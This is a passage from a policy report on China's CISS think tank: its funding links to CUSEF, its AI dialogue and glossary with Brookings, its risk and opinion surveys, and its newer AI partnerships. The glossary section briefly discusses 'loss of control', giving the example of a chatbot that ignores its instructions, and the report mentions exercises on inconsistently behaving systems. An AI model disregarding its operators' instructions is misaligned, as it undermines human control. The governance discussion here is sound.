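Tung's position is the strongest of these points, because he held high political office in China while associated with the foundation. The registrations are weaker evidence, because American law requires them for many kinds of political and publicity work for foreign organizations, including private ones. They do not by themselves show that the Party controls CUSEF.

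CUSEF disputes this account. It describes itself as "privately funded", independent and non-governmental, according to *The China-U.S. Exchange Foundation and United Front Lobbying Laundering in American Politics*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In January 2018, the month the press reported the Texas refusal, executive director Alan Wong wrote to the *Washington Post* that private donations supported CUSEF and that its programs helped Americans and Chinese understand each other. The Jamestown Foundation replied that CUSEF's united front ties were "hiding in plain sight".

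Wong addresses where the money comes from, while the critics are mainly concerned with who leads the foundation and what it is for. Both could be right, since private donors can fund an organization led by a senior political figure. The criticism has limited relevance to CISS because Moolenaar's letter does not mention the center, and the one CUSEF grant on record was for a conference where the Party's role was already obvious from the list of speakers.

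Foreign institutions have kept working with CISS despite all this. Xiao and colleagues counted 14 rounds of the Brookings dialogue by June 2026. In July 2026, the center signed a memorandum of understanding with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, according to CISS (2026). CISS's *Events* lists visitors that autumn from research institutes in South Korea, Germany and Singapore. These partners evidently find the center worth their time, but their cooperation doesn't show that they consider it independent.

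They may value its closeness to the government. An American who wants to learn how Chinese officials think, or to put an idea in front of them, gains little from talking to a scholar whom those officials ignore. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, defended unofficial talks on similar grounds in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. Officials rarely have time to study every problem at length, so outside experts can look for possible areas of agreement, and governments can then adopt the results or deny any part in them. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who interviewed him, noted that he had met skepticism about such talks inside and outside government.

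Some evidence supports Edelman's view. Kahl pointed out that the experts had agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. But the presidents might have done so anyway, because neither government had much reason to want a machine to make that decision. Xiao thought the dialogue had met its original aims, but also said that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

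Closeness to government also has a drawback, because a foreign participant may simply hear official policy from an unofficial speaker. In his half of the 2020 article, for example, Allen, then president of Brookings, wrote that the shared understandings were those of the experts and not necessarily of their governments. Fu's half sounded more like a government spokesperson, saying that "China is ready to work with the U.S." on governing AI.

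## How the research programs grew, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 CISS started two of its main programs, China Forum and, in October, the AI dialogue with Brookings. It added a yearly survey of expert opinion on risks in 2021 and a public opinion survey in 2022. From 2024 it expanded its AI work to new partners and subjects.

China Forum brings together scholars, former senior officials, business people and media experts. CISS says the forum's aim is "telling China's story and helping the world understand China". CISS lists a yearbook for each of its first four years. One of the forum's event series has covered Chinese electric cars in Europe, terrorism, the South China Sea and nuclear risk. Another covers current events, including the war with Iran and the meetings between Trump and Xi, and reached its twelfth session in September 2026. The forum also produces two podcasts, one of them on AI.

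Some of this work is very close to official communication. In April 2023 Da Wei, vice chair of China Forum, answered journalists' questions at a Foreign Ministry briefing on a conversation between the Chinese and Ukrainian leaders. The ministry probably wanted someone other than its own officials to speak, which helps only if journalists see him as separate from the ministry.

### The AI dialogue with Brookings

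The American side proposed the dialogue. In the Brookings webinar transcript, Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings approached Fu Ying after the center's AI session at the World Peace Forum in July 2019 and asked about holding talks between the two countries.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. He feared that each side would build up military AI because it misread the other, and that they could end up in a conflict neither wanted. A computer program had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, and the two sides had few ways to explain their intentions to each other. He also thought that rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun as understandings between two powers, and hoped the same could happen with AI.

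Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China doesn't know about these failures, they will expect it to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and they may skip safeguards themselves to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. The memos showed that experts on both sides knew the dangers, which removed one reason to rush. But a military can understand a danger and still accept it to gain an advantage.

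The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution designed many of them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. In some later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Schneider said people could discuss frightening subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons more easily this way. The scenarios each side proposed also showed what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone kept returning to the need for human control.

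By CISS's count, the group has grown from more than 20 participants in the fifth round, held by video in October 2021, to more than 30 in the eighth (CISS, 2023) and more than 40 in the fourteenth (CISS, 2026).

| Round | Date | Place | Subjects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Core terminology |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | Six terms, mostly military |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms, scenarios, cooperation on governance |
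| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Risks of advanced AI |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Tiers of risk, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

The talks have moved from weapons towards the dangers of advanced AI in general. According to CISS (2024), the teams were still discussing terms, scenarios and governance at the tenth round, but less than four months later they opened the eleventh with a session on advanced AI risks. CISS reported that in Dubai they ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The teams met again between rounds in Geneva in June 2026, and CISS lists further talks in New York that September.

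### The glossary

The dialogue's main written product is a glossary of AI terms, which the two institutions published in August 2024. At the ninth round the teams discussed its first six entries: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. According to Brookings, they compared the definitions their own governments' agencies had published. They did not try to negotiate shared ones. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by a precedent, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that five nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

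This kind of comparison is useful because two negotiators could both support "human control" but have different rules in mind. In a Chinese entry, CISS wrote that people should keep the ability to intervene when "intelligent weapons" reach relatively high levels of autonomy. This appears weaker than requiring a person to approve every attack, because a weapon could choose and strike a target by itself as long as someone could stop it.

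In February 2025 the teams began work on terms for AI risk. They proposed 20 terms, and each team defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) covers "loss of control". It found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI, so it built one from the ordinary meaning of control. It distinguishes two cases. In the first, a system does not operate according to its rules or to what people want. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that ignores its instructions but can still be switched off by its operators would fit only the first. The choice between these meanings would matter in any agreement between governments, because a duty to report every loss of control would cover far more incidents under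 the first than under the second.

### What the two sides agreed on, and its influence

By early 2024 the experts had reached three main understandings on weapons. The first was that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction and proportionality, which require attackers to tell civilians from military targets and avoid excessive civilian harm. The second was that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. The third was that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The third is the most definite, because each side can decide for itself how much oversight is "appropriate" under the second.

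Presidents Biden and Xi later endorsed the nuclear principle, and Meserole saw events since 2019 as some support for his hope that agreement between the two countries could spread. Brookings said the experts had worked discreetly partly to build the governments' confidence in dealing with each other directly. But when officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after nine rounds of the expert dialogue over more than four years, Ryan Hass of Brookings called the result "shambolic". He blamed poor diplomatic preparation and said the two governments had come with different expectations about the agenda.

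Hass doesn't expect steady progress. He said some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others brought sudden advances. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, also described the progress from 2019 to 2024 as halting.

The participants have since presented their work to officials more openly. In September 2025, Xiao and Edelman described the dialogue's results at a New York roundtable whose audience included government representatives from the United States, Britain, Kenya and Denmark, according to CISS (2025).

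In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) proposed an agenda with three parts: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider social effects such as those on jobs and children. Xiao thought the first offered the clearest chance of early cooperation and suggested that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts for AI incidents. The first two subjects had been on the agenda at the earlier dialogue's meetings in Dubai and Munich, so that dialogue had at least done preliminary work on what Xiao, one of its leading members, recommends to governments. The article also criticized Beijing for not having set out a clear public agenda, which made it more even-handed than Xiao's essay in the center's June collection.

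### Risk reports and opinion surveys

Since early 2021, CISS has asked Chinese experts each year which external dangers could hurt the country most in the year ahead. It uses the Delphi method, in which panelists answer several rounds of questionnaires and usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. For the 2023 edition, CISS (2023) invited 41 people from universities, government departments, companies and the media. CISS's *External Security Risks for China in 2024* (2024) drew on 40 people.

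The 2023 edition named ten risks:

- rivalry with the United States
- tension in the Taiwan Strait
- the security of partner countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program
- a nuclear missile crisis in Northeast Asia
- competition over supply chains
- new variants of COVID-19
- slower growth in the world economy
- "black gold", presumably meaning oil
- the war in Ukraine
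- difficulties with the European Union

AI was not on the list, although the center had been discussing it with Brookings for more than three years. According to CISS, the 2025 edition warned that policy changes under Trump, a slow world economy and worsening conflicts could together bring China to a turning point.

The 2026 edition ranked Taiwan as the top risk. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Taiwan, Chips, and the War in Ukraine* (2026) summarizes the edition and explains that the experts assessed each risk by its likelihood, consequences and manageability. They linked Taiwan to two other dangers, worse relations with Japan and tension in the South China Sea. At least one foreign government, then, uses these reports as a guide to Chinese thinking, which is probably their best use. CISS chooses the panel and all its members are Chinese, so the results are better evidence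 of what well-placed people in China worry about than of how likely the dangers are.

The opinion survey asks similar questions of the general public. CISS first ran it in November 2022, with a stratified sample of 2,661 adults. Of these, 49.8 percent thought the world was safe and 19.9 percent thought it was not. Respondents scored the influence of major powers out of five, giving China 4.36 and the United States 4.22, although those with a university degree put the United States slightly ahead, according to CISS. Nearly 40 percent blamed the tension between the two countries on the United States alone.

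Only 186 respondents were over 60, so the results for older people are less certain, even though CISS weighted the sample by age. According to one headline, nearly 40 percent considered China's security environment safe. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's age breakdown, in which 73 percent of those aged 18 to 44, who made up more than half the sample, gave that answer.

CISS describes the survey as a "filter-free" picture of China. But nearly 40 percent of respondents named state-run media as their main source on international security, and some people may be careful about what they tell a pollster about foreign policy. The survey can still show differences within the public, such as the more cautious views of better-educated people.

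CISS published a second edition of its public opinion survey in 2024 and a third on 31 December 2025. The third, *2025 Public Opinion Survey Report Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), again promises an "unfiltered" view. Two weeks later, Dong Ting presented the findings to foreign media and to experts from two American institutions, the Carter Center and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, according to CISS's *The 9th "China Forum Face-to-Face Dialogue" Successfully Held* (2026).

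### New partners in AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025 CISS held four dialogues on AI and security with European experts, in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organization that mediates in armed conflicts. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes two of the cases the participants discussed. In one, a military system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat, and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about the incident. In the other, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm on land, and it is unclear whether the designers, the operators or their superiors are accountable.

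The main practical recommendation was to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge and intervene. This conflicts with using such systems for speed, one of their main purposes, and a commander who fears that the enemy will act first has little reason to wait. The participants recognized the difficulty of urgent situations but did not resolve it. They consistently agreed only that the risks were urgent and that the talks should continue. CISS has since hosted a fifth round.

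The same document says the center's AI project, which has foreign partners, also does research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance.

CISS and the Carnegie Endowment discussed AI in April 2025, and trade and regional politics that October. At the April talks, participants agreed on the need to coordinate AI safety standards more closely and share experience of regulation (CISS, 2025). They also discussed a global system to monitor misuse by non-state actors, and Lu warned that many developing countries want AI but lack the means to manage its risks. On 11 October, CISS brought more than 30 experts from nine countries, including Russia, Israel and Pakistan, to a symposium in Beijing on AI in armed conflict and how to govern it (CISS, 2025).

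On 4 and 5 December 2025, the center held a symposium in Beijing with the International Committee of the Red Cross on the use of technology in humanitarian work. The resulting report, which CISS posted in May 2026, says that AI could make aid more efficient but also brings security risks.

CISS's *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026) examines how groups outside government might misuse AI, what this would mean for international security, and how to reduce the risk through national measures and international cooperation. In Brookings' essay collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of both teams in the Brookings dialogue asked whether the two countries could coordinate against such misuse and whether that would be enough without also helping other countries.

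The center's essay collection came out in June 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed on new talks. Its overall argument is that the United States and China can compete in AI and still cooperate on dangers that threaten both. Xiao and colleagues cover safety, military uses, disinformation and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do.

Sun Chenghao's essay has the most specific proposals. Sun wants China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept human control over nuclear weapons, and then to extend the principle to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and proposes instead that the two countries identify the risks at each step of deploying and using these weapons and agree on red lines. Since he also expects little openness between them about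 nuclear forces, it is hard to see how either could check that the other was keeping to those lines.

In the essay on AGI, Lu questioned the assumption that technology and business will mainly drive AGI's development while governments only support or regulate it. He thought AGI was too uncertain, expensive and far-reaching in its effects for that assumption to hold.

At the 2025 webinar, Hass said that the Chinese team seemed more skeptical than the Americans about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese tradition that sees intelligence as endless learning from experience, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical uses. The second explanation seems stronger, because business priorities can change faster than a philosophical tradition. Xiao noted that by September 2026 the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and a co-founder of another, Z.ai,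 had both discussed AGI in public.

CISS has also brought its work on definitions to the United Nations. At UN consultations on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Xiao explained China's understanding of the key terms, drawing on official documents, according to CISS (2026). China's disarmament ambassador briefed the delegation during the visit.

### Students, the annual forum and subjects other than AI

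The center covers AI more in its publications than in its events. Of the 12 latest research reports on its website, dated April 2024 to September 2026, seven are about AI. But of 11 recent seminars and lectures on its home page in November 2026, CISS identified only two as about AI, one on military uses and one on biosecurity. Others covered China's role as a mediator, Australia's policy in the South Pacific, and American and European strategies in Asia. The center's main seminar series had reached its 105th session by then.

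The center's home page lists two research programs besides the one on AI. One studies AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The other is a platform for observing the water of the Mekong, called the Lancang in China. The river is a security matter because Chinese dams affect the countries downstream. In late 2025 the center's researchers went to Cambodia and Laos to study how the countries along the river govern it.

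The International Forum on Security and Strategy began with the January 2019 meeting on security in the Asia-Pacific and held its seventh edition in March 2025. That year CISS added a parallel session for 17 young leaders, according to CUSEF.

Students have their own program, CISS Youth. Its members organize lectures, seminars, roundtables and a large annual forum, and the center pays for outstanding members to speak at international meetings "as the voice of China", according to CISS (2024). Their events have included a yearly conference on the United States. The program was in its fourth cohort by January 2024. Huang Ying, that cohort's secretary-general, is now one of the center's doctoral research fellows.
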